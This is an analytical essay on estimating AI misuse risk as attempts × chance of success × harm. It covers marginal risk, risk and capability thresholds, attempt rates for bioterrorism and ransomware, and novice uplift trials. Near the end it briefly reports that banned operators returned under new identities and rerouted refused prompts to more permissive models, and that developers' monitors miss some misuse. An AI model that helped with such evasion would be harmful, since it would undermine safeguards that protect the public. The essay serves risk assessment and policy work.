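# Multiplying attempt rates, AI uplift and harm into one misuse-risk figure

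## The formula and the thresholds it is meant to serve

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and misuse is the use of such a model to help carry out deliberate harm, such as breaking into a company's network or committing an act of bioterrorism. Developers test their models for this danger before release. In one kind of test, some novices attempt a task relevant to an attack with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. If the model helps novices, the developer and any regulator who reads the result still have to work out how much more harm to expect.

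Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a hypothetical study finding that a model enables 10% more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus, and asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes. The study result alone can't answer this, because it doesn't show how many of those people would ever try, how many attempts would succeed or how many people would then die. Some researchers therefore propose estimating these quantities separately and multiplying them to express a model's misuse risk as a single figure in deaths or dollars per year.

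### The product and where it comes from

In its plain form the calculation is

expected harm per year = N × p × h

Here N is the attempt rate, the expected number of serious attempts at a given misuse per year; p is the probability that an attempt succeeds; and h is the consequence, the harm that one successful attempt does, in deaths or in money. For a rare misuse, N may be 0.02, or one attempt every fifty years on average. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this product to each "pathway", meaning one type of attack by one route, and add up the results.

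Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three factors but split the attempt rate into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor per year. The split is useful because a model may draw in new attackers and may also let existing ones work faster, and an expert may have views about only one of these effects. Since records of AI-assisted attacks are scarce, most of their numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and their uncertainty from specialists. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and analysts then combine the results.

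Uplift is the change in p that access to the model causes, and tests with novices try to measure it. Percentage points are a safer unit for uplift than ratios. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and a rise from 20% to 40% both double an attacker's chances, but the second adds 2,000 times as many successes for the same number of attempts.

Safety engineers will find little here that is strange. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out, already defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The nearer ancestor, though, is terrorism risk analysis, where the harm depends on somebody's decision to attack. In the 2004 fiscal year the US Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to the 50 urban areas that it thought most at risk, and critics complained that the shares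 did not follow the risk. Willis, Morral, Kelly and Medby, of the research institute RAND, took up the problem in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) and proposed a definition:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way within a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage, and consequence is the expected amount of damage from an attack that does. These terms correspond closely, but not perfectly, to N × p × h. Vulnerability describes the target, including its walls and guards, whereas an AI model mostly changes what the attacker can do. A probability of attack suits rare events, while a count of attempts also suits frauds and intrusions that happen every day.

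The RAND formula also makes plain a distinction on which much of the later argument turns. If an analyst multiplies only vulnerability and consequence, the result is a conditional risk: the harm to expect given that an attack takes place. Once the analyst weights that figure by how likely the attack is, it becomes an unconditional risk. The RAND authors thought threat probably the most uncertain of the three terms, because it concerns the goals, motives and capabilities of terrorists, and intelligence supports only crude estimates of those. (Later critics have objected to the formula itself, chiefly because its terms depend on one another.)

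A variant for AI replaces the count of attempts with a chain of probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give it as a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

This yields a probability, not an amount of harm. Assessors rate severity separately, on a six-level scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. They then place the likelihood in one of nine bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, and read a risk level off a table that combines the two. The middle term alone covers how many people try and how often, though Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the assessor must allow for the number of opportunities over the period and for cases where one step makes a later one more likely. Their result is also an absolute risk, so to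 learn what a particular model adds, an assessor has to subtract the risk that would exist without it.

### What the model adds

Baseline risk is the estimated risk if the AI model were not available. Marginal risk is the risk with the model available minus that baseline. Each of the two is a product of three factors, so marginal risk is the difference between two products:

marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × h₀)

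The subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. It is tempting to shorten this to attempts × uplift × harm. The shorter version is correct if attempts and harm per success are the same in both worlds, because N and h then factor out and leave N × (p₁ − p₀) × h. It is incorrect in general, and a little algebra brings out what it omits:

marginal risk = N₀ × (p₁ − p₀) × h₀ + (N₁ − N₀) × p₁ × h₀ + N₁ × p₁ × (h₁ − h₀)

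Attempts × uplift × harm is only the first term. The N₁ − N₀ term covers attempts that nobody would have made without the model, and the h₁ − h₀ term covers how much more harm each success does because of the model.

Suppose criminals try a certain fraud 200 times a year, one try in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A new AI model may change any of these three numbers.

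| What changes | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year | Marginal risk | Baseline attempts × uplift × baseline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 200 | 5% | $1m | $10m | – | – |
| Success only | 200 | 8% | $1m | $16m | $6m | $6m |
| Success and attempts | 300 | 8% | $1m | $24m | $14m | $6m |
| Success, attempts and harm | 300 | 8% | $1.25m | $30m | $20m | $6m |
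| Attempts only | 300 | 5% | $1m | $15m | $5m | $0 |

The short version gives the right answer when only the success rate changes, but it captures less than half of the increase when there are also 100 more attempts. The last row is perhaps the most awkward case for anyone who relies on uplift tests alone, because the expected loss rises by half when more people try, even though nobody's chance of success has improved.

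Anterola and colleagues state the full difference and note that a model may affect volume, success, harm or some combination. In their central calculations for cyber attacks, they let the volume of attacks rise, and on some pathways the success rate too, but hold harm per success fixed. Murray and colleagues ask their experts about all three. For example, the size of a ransom may depend on how much help the attacker had.

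The phrase "if the AI model were not available" also sets a baseline in which every other model remains available. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, a new one may add almost nothing to the risk, even though the two together add a great deal compared with a world without AI. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using attackers who make little or no use of AI as their baseline. If ten successive releases each add $1 million a year to the existing risk, every one stays within a $2 million limit on marginal risk, but together they raise the yearly loss by $10 million. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to compare against "appropriate base cases", which is sound advice but leaves open which cases are appropriate. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold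 for cyber attacks specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds specify no comparison.

### Expected harm and the chance of a very large loss

N × p × h is an average, and for rare disasters no actual year's toll is close to it. Righetti estimates that, without the help of advanced AI, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, and that the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. In nearly every year, the toll from this cause would be zero. If an epidemic did happen, his estimates range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

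Two very different misuses can therefore have the same expected harm. Suppose one is a petty fraud that succeeds 1,000 times a year at $10,000 a time, and the other is an attack on a payment system that has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding in a given year and would cost $10 billion. Both have an expected harm of $10 million a year. A regulator who limits expected harm has to treat them alike, but a regulator who limits the probability of exceeding a stated loss, for instance to one chance in 10,000 per year of losing more than $1 billion, will accept the risk of the fraud but not that of the attack.

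To work with a limit of this second kind an analyst needs more than the mean of h. For rare events the yearly chance of a loss above some level L is roughly

N × p × P(a success costs more than L)

so the estimate depends on how the damage from a success is spread out, and especially on its extreme end. Murray and colleagues obtain such figures by simulation. They give each factor a range of values, draw from the ranges many times over, multiply each set of draws and look at the spread of the results, which lets them make claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". The RAND authors saw the case for attending to the extreme end, since an expected value often misrepresents the risk of rare and extreme events, but they stayed with expected values all the same. Estimates of the extremes, they argued, depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions when history offers so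 few cases. That trade-off carries over to AI misuse more or less intact: the limit that better fits a catastrophe is also the one that the data support least.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A misuse-risk figure becomes useful once there is a limit to compare it with. A risk threshold sets such a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which limit what a model can do or help someone do, without estimating how often that would happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance as a product of quantified severity and quantified probability.

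*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the founding statement of the case for risk thresholds. It gives the example of a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This threshold limits marginal risk, and it applies to the chance of a stated loss rather than the average loss.

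Their main argument is that risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about harm, and a capability matters only so far as it leads to harm. A company that measures its risks in a common unit can also spend its safety budget consistently, instead of guarding heavily against one danger and lightly against a worse one. If it fixes its limit in advance, it also has less room to talk itself into a release afterwards. Murray and colleagues add that an analysis of capabilities alone often misses who the attackers are, what they would attack and how the harm would come about. A capability threshold also requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Whoever sets the threshold at "helps a novice do this task" has decided that the harm beyond that point is too much, but, as Raman and colleagues observe, this leaves the tolerance for risk implicit.

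However, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that the risk is hard to estimate in the first place. A developer can test a model's capabilities now but can only forecast future attacks. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing lives and losses against benefits, and Koessler et al. regard governments as the most legitimate parties to do that. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) raises the concern that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. This concern applies to capability tests too, but an estimate with three or more uncertain factors leaves more room for optimistic assumptions.

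Raman and colleagues argue, against Koessler and colleagues, that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield a very broad plausible range and no clear line. Righetti's estimate partly supports this. If future models pass the capability thresholds he describes and nobody adds further safeguards, he puts the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. A limit of 1% a year falls inside that range, so a regulator could not tell from the estimate whether the model had crossed it. A limit of one in 10,000 a year falls below the entire range. How much the uncertainty matters therefore depends on the limit. For risks that cannot be quantified, participants at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended systematic qualitative modelling instead.

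Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung draw their comparisons from industries that already use numerical limits. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft years. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets two figures for the annual risk that accidents at a site kill 100 people or more. A new site should at least meet 1 in 100,000, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. These comparisons show that regulators can work with explicit limits on very small probabilities, but they lend less support to the estimates of AI misuse risk themselves. Aircraft engineers can start from long records of how often systems fail in ordinary use, while an AI developer estimating misuse has to predict what hostile people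 will choose to do.

The three authors therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. They argue that risk thresholds should play a more direct part if risk estimates become more reliable. Anterola and colleagues place their own cyber calculation at the second step, helping to set capability thresholds, and state that it does not determine release decisions.

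The middle step is easy to carry out on the invented fraud. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a marginal risk of $3 million a year. This limit applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone must accept before use, so the figures should describe the model with its safeguards on. With 200 tries a year and $1 million lost per success, the largest tolerable uplift is $3 million ÷ (200 × $1 million), or 1.5 percentage points. The developer can then test the model against a capability threshold, which is that it must not raise a fraudster's chance of success from 5% to more than 6.5%. But this calculation assumes that the number of tries stays at 200. If the model's release raises it to 300, expected losses rise from $10 million to $15 million even if no one's chance of success improves. That $5 million increase already exceeds the limit, so no capability threshold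 for uplift could keep the risk within it.

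## Estimating how often people would try

The fraud example took 200 tries a year as given. For a real misuse someone has to build that number, usually out of three others:

attempt rate = people in a position to try × share who try in a given year × tries per person per year

For frauds and intrusions, an analyst can compare the estimate with police files and victims' reports. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic with an infectious virus, so the analyst has to estimate the share of people who would try by looking at other rare crimes.

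### From a population to a number of tries

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, works through the case of a lone attacker, starting with the number of potential attackers. American universities award about 2,600 doctorates a year in laboratory biology. He multiplies this by 16 for the yearly cohorts still of working age, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the estimate from the United States to the world. The 16 is lower than the actual number of working-age cohorts because earlier cohorts were smaller or learned less relevant skills. The result is just under 90,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources. He uses similar steps to estimate that there are about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and about 200 million others.

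Intent is much harder to estimate. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put at least a month of sustained effort into making a virus as a weapon in a given year. Telling a pollster that a pandemic might be a good thing does not count. He estimates 0.3 tries per million person-years for the biology PhDs, 0.03 for the science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. In his scenario with more capable AI, he doubles the last two rates. Because these rates count people, the third factor in the formula is effectively one.

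Applying the rates to everyone in each group gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, two of them by the least qualified people. Righetti applies the rates only to people he thinks could carry the work through, and gets a 1% chance of an attack in a given year. Both uses are legitimate, but each attempt rate has to be multiplied by the chance of success for the same people. Multiplying the 2.6 attempts by a capable attacker's chance of success would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 200.

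The attempt rate also depends on the one-month minimum. From bomb plots and other terrorist planning, Righetti infers that about half of those still trying give up with each doubling of the time required. Of the people who put in one month, about 32% would go on to three months and 8% to a year. Raising the minimum to a year would therefore make the attempt rate about one-twelfth as high.

### Reference classes for intent

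Most terrorists have little reason to start an epidemic. They want attention for a cause, which they can get with far less work by using a bomb, and an infectious disease may kill the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards agents that do not spread from person to person. But there are doomsday cults and people who want humanity gone, and an attacker who works alone may have fewer allies to protect. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the motive to cause an epidemic was exceptionally rare, though several found an attempt once in a generation plausible.

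He puts a number on this using reference classes, sets of past events similar enough to stand in for the one he cannot observe.

| Reference class | Tries or events per million person-years | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of unconventional weapons | 0.01 | Errors in both directions roughly cancel |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 in his main text, 0.0025 in his appendix | About as frequent as epidemic terrorism |
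| Public mass shootings in the US | 0.015 | More than ten times too frequent |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Forecasting survey, science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Forecasting survey, biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

The closest class consists of people who have sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. That suggests six or seven cases among some 21 million graduates over thirty years, or one per 100 million person-years (0.01 per million). This rate is probably too high because it assumes that anyone who sought another germ would have sought an epidemic virus had it been feasible. It is also too low in that it assumes the compilers found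 every case. Righetti treats the two errors as offsetting each other. His colleague Rose Hadshar reviewed the history for groups that would really have pursued a pandemic agent. She identified one strong candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, and put the expected number of cases since 1970 at only about 2.5. That gives a rate more than four times lower.

Other kinds of rare violence have better statistics. Commercial pilots attempted six murder-suicides between 1970 and 2024, about one per 3 million pilot-years, and the United States had 158 public mass shootings from 1976 to 2018, about one per 66 million adult-years. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than either, but he also suspects that the databases miss many attempts. To balance the two, he assumes that people worldwide attempt it at about the same rate as Americans plot to kill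 their president, which he puts at 0.1 per million person-years.

That figure looks like a mistake. It comes from a list of 32 plots since the Second World War. There were about 175 million American adults on average over those nearly eighty years, so 32 plots is roughly one per 400 million person-years. Righetti's appendix uses this rate, but the main text has 32 plots per 400 million person-years. The corrected rate for the class is about 0.0025 per million person-years, which is below the rate for the CBRN class instead of ten times above it.

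A third approach starts from how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic. Righetti compares the size of online communities devoted to misanthropy, the apocalypse and radical ecology with that of movements that pollsters have measured, and concludes that between 0.05% and 0.5% of American adults might endorse such a view. He then assumes that a small share of them hold a violent version of it, that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those act on it in a year, and that 10% to 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic. The middle result is one try per 2.1 billion person-years. He treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who act for no ideology. The true rate may still be lower, because some members of a misanthropy forum are joking, and the rates of acting on a belief come from jihadists, the far right and environmental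 activists, whose movements have recruiters and comrades.

The survey gave far higher estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. They asked what proportion of biology experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, with a meaningful intention of killing more than 10,000 people. Righetti puts the typical answer at one in 100,000 for biology experts and one in 10 million for non-experts, though two respondents went as high as one in 1,000. Among his 150,000 biology PhDs, one in 1,000 would mean 150 people working on such a weapon in one year. He calls some of the implied numbers absurd, suspects that respondents misread the question, and uses the survey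 only as an upper bound.

Righetti is probably right about the extreme answers, since 150 projects of that kind every year would be hard to hide. The central answers are harder to dismiss. A rate of one in 100,000 implies one or two attempts a year by people with biology PhDs. That is more than thirty times Righetti's own rate for that group, but no public record rules it out. Six experts and five superforecasters later reviewed his report, and most arrived at overall estimates close to his. But they had read his evidence first, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

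His final rate for science graduates is 0.03 per million, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. This is the geometric midpoint between the CBRN class at 0.01 and the assassination class at 0.1; with the corrected assassination figure, the midpoint would be 0.005. His rate is also twice the American rate of public mass shootings, though he considers that crime over ten times more common than epidemic terrorism. The comparison is inexact because the shootings are completed attacks and his rate counts attempts. The appendix averages the incident-based and belief-based classes and arrives at 0.001 per million. At that rate, 20 million science graduates would make one attempt in fifty years, which fits the interviews better. The report's two rates differ by a factor of thirty, and so does the expected harm calculated from them.

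### What the records leave out

If the police foil a plot early, or the plotter loses interest, the case may never reach a database. Ricin, a plant poison, suggests how many cases may be missing. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of intent was above ten a year, more than thirty times the public figure. Their estimate is an impression rather than a count, but it is plausible, because state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have prevented, and the police may prefer to keep a case quiet.

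Missing attempts do not always distort a risk estimate. Suppose records include ten attempts at some attack, two of them successful, but another ninety failed unnoticed. The recorded attempt rate is ten times too low and the recorded success rate ten times too high, so their product is still two successes. These errors no longer cancel if the success rate comes from another source, such as a laboratory trial with novices. Missing attempts therefore do distort an estimate that multiplies the result of an uplift test by a historical attempt rate.

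Even a complete record of past attempts might not predict future rates, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and individuals with no link to any group carried out half of them. Some studies find that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation, so one widely reported biological plot might prompt several others. COVID-19 could also have prompted attempts, but it does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda. Righetti concludes only that forecasts based on past rates should have wider margins of error.

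Very low rates are also hard to estimate from past experience. If the true rate is one attempt in 100 years, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is 74%. At one in 1,000 years it is 97%, and at one in 10,000 it is 99.7%. Thirty years without an attempt is therefore slight evidence against the first rate and almost no help in choosing between the other two. Ruling out one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attempt. The choice between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 therefore rests on analogy and judgement, and it changes the expected harm by a factor of ten.

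### Counting attempts in cybercrime

Criminals break into companies for money often enough that there are statistics on it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the attempt rate for one kind of ransomware attack, in which a gang of about ten people encrypts and steals a medium-sized firm's data and demands payment. Such gangs are usually "affiliates" that use software from a larger criminal group.

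LockBit, once the most active supplier, had 193 affiliates at its peak. Murray and colleagues assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others, for a total of 700. They treat roughly 200 of these as gangs of the right size. Of those 200, 40% target firms of the right size. Of the gangs that do, 40% both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of that group get in by exploiting a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.

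They estimate tries per gang from the labour each attack takes. Half of all attacks fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is a little over four person-days, which they round up to five. Six people working full time could then manage six attacks a week. They halve this because a small gang can't coordinate so many at once, which gives about 150 a year. A separate estimate from historical data gives 350. They settle on 200, with a range from 75 to 500, so ten gangs make about 2,000 tries a year.

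Much of this is assumption as well, and the forty-to-one range on the number of gangs is not much narrower than Righetti's hundred-to-one range on intent. The statistics also don't count attempts directly, because investigators and the gangs themselves mostly publish victims. LockBit's affiliates averaged about three victims a year each. The advantage of modelling cybercrime is that errors come to light. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's losses are flat, something in the estimate is wrong.

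Murray and colleagues estimate new attackers and faster attacks separately, and in the ransomware case each estimate needs different evidence. Whether new gangs appear depends on what keeps them out. If the obstacle is technical skill, a capable model removes it, but if it is start-up money or criminal contacts, the model helps much less. Existing gangs' attack rate depends on whether labour limits them. In the calculation above, halving the work per attack would double the ceiling from 150 to 300 attacks a year without any new gangs. However, every extra attack gives investigators another chance to catch the gang.

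Policing also affects the two numbers separately, and not always as intended. After authorities disrupted LockBit in 2024, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68.

Experts still disagree about the attempt rate after it is split into factors. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate how increasingly capable AI would change each factor in the ransomware model. Their answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of actors, than for the chances of success at each step, and the spread in quantity estimates widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed one but the number of gangs has no upper limit. The researchers also had a language model play five kinds of security expert. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its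 quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%.

### Misuse that developers observe

AI companies can see some attempts directly, because people make them on the companies' own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic states that it chose these cases as the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. The cases show some of what people have tried, but counting them would not give an attempt rate.

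One number in the report does come from a systematic search, but it is not a count of attempts to cause harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. In a sentence quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, Anthropic says it searched activity associated with adversarial state institutions and describes the 35 efforts as "most of them ordinary civilian science, but some with notable dual-use potential". Annualizing the count to more than 400 attempts a year would therefore misread it. The search also did not cover lone attackers. Even in the five biological cases that Anthropic singled out, the users were working scientists, and the company could not be certain that they meant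 harm.

Counting accounts is also unreliable. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one operator whose accounts Anthropic had banned returned under new identities, so one actor can look like several. When Claude refused prompts, the same operator's platform sent them to other companies' more permissive models, where Anthropic could no longer see them. Safeguards also affect which model appears in the count. Anthropic's filters kept a bird flu researcher off its more capable models, and the researcher continued with weaker ones. A low count on a company's strongest model may therefore reflect effective blocking or poor detection as easily as a lack of interest.

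Murray and colleagues cite researchers who drew on a larger collection of more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI, but those researchers used it to pick out representative types of attack, not to estimate how often people try.

A developer that applied the same detection rule to its data every month could report a trend, provided that users did not learn to evade the rule. It could also plant test accounts to estimate how many its monitors miss. If the monitors caught 40 of 100 planted accounts, the true number of similar accounts would be around two and a half times the number detected. Even then, the developer would know only how often people try to use its model for harm, and most of those attempts may never lead to an attempt at the harm itself.

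### Who could know the rate better

Righetti expects further research to find intent harder to estimate than the other terms in his model, and suggests that government agencies with private information may have more options. They can see some of what public databases lack, such as foiled plots and informants' reports. For ricin, an agency with access to the relevant case files could probably establish whether the American rate is nearer to 0.3 or to 10 a year, though gaps in local reporting would leave some doubt.

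Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by Scripps News, that AI providers will gain a view of threats in real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". A provider can see a worrying series of questions but usually not who is asking or why. An investigator may know a suspect's history but nothing about their conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic already shares some findings with authorities and other companies. Matching cases across these organizations would help remove duplicates and distinguish curiosity from intent.

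For epidemic viruses, secret files may help less. The estimate should rise sharply if they contain several serious plots that the public never heard of. But if they contain none, the agencies know only that such attempts are rare or well hidden, and they can't tell any better than anyone else whether to expect one attempt every 1,000 years or one every 10,000.

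## Estimating how much a model raises the chance of success

Developers can test part of the next factor, the chance of success p, but they can't let anyone attempt the attack itself. Every estimate of uplift therefore starts from a substitute, such as a harmless laboratory exercise or a benchmark score. Much of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from the substitute to the attack.

### Trials with novices

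*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

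Five people in the internet group completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference between the rates matters more for the product N × p × h. It is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of about −10 to +7 calculated from the same counts. Nine successes are too few to justify entering zero for uplift because the result was "not significant", since the interval includes a rise of seven points, which would have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few people finishing, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

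Their other results lean towards some uplift. More people succeeded at growing cells with models than without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes a small negative effect, so it is more useful as a range in a risk calculation than as proof that the models helped.

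Tests on a computer show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models beat unaided experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because ten participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random.

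| Trial and task | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 points | about 3.4 |

Anthropic's earlier trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this finding contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. However, earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

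Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by doing the work, could explain the gap between the laboratory and computer results. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts in November 2026 for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. The 2025 result will therefore understate the uplift from current models if bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, though it may hold for longer if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

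A laboratory trial also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention and then join the steps together. These omissions make both groups' success rates too high as estimates of p, but they could bias the uplift estimate in either direction, depending on how much a model helps with the missing parts. Other features of the trial probably reduced uplift. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. An attacker with a year to spare could work for longer, study at home and learn to make fuller use of a model.

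Righetti, a senior author of the trial, accepts in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects. The trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. He proposes about two large trials a year to help interpret the cheaper benchmarks that developers run on every model. This is sensible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial gives a bad result, but it helps little if the developer can't withdraw the model.

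Trials with novices are also weak evidence about skilled attackers. MCNAIR's outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Experts start from a higher p, so a model may add more percentage points for them even if it multiplies their chances by less. But as METR points out, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. MCNAIR's reviewers urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

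### Percentage points, ratios and odds

An increase in the chance of success can look too large as a ratio or too small in percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 1%, for example, is tenfold but less than one percentage point. At 1,000 attempts a year, it means nine more successes a year. At one attempt every ten years, it means one more success in about 1,100 years, but if each success killed a million people, that would still add 900 expected deaths a year. A limit on ratios alone would forbid some trivial increases, and a limit of, say, five percentage points would allow a rare catastrophe to become many times more likely.

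Ratios are nevertheless useful for carrying a result from a trial to an attack. In the laboratory trial, the success rate for growing cells was 55.3% without AI and 68.8% with it, a difference of 13.5 points or a ratio of about 1.25. Suppose an attack needs this step and several others, and has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Adding 13.5 points would put the chance with AI at 13.6%, while multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.125%. Multiplying is right if the model helps with no other step and the steps are independent, because the other steps reduce both probabilities by the same factor. Adding the points would then overstate the uplift by a factor of more than 500. If the model helps with the other steps too, the true ratio is larger than 1.25, but a trial of cell culture can't show by how much.

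Odds ratios can also be misread as ratios of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. The two ratios are nearly equal when probabilities are very small, but differ more as probabilities increase. A rise from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds but makes success only 1.6 times as likely, and multiplying the original 50% by four would give a probability of 200%.

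Even a correctly measured uplift ratio may not apply to total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Both numbers could hold if, for example, novices account for a quarter of the existing risk and the risk from them grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, which gives a total of 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times the original.

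### From benchmark scores to probabilities

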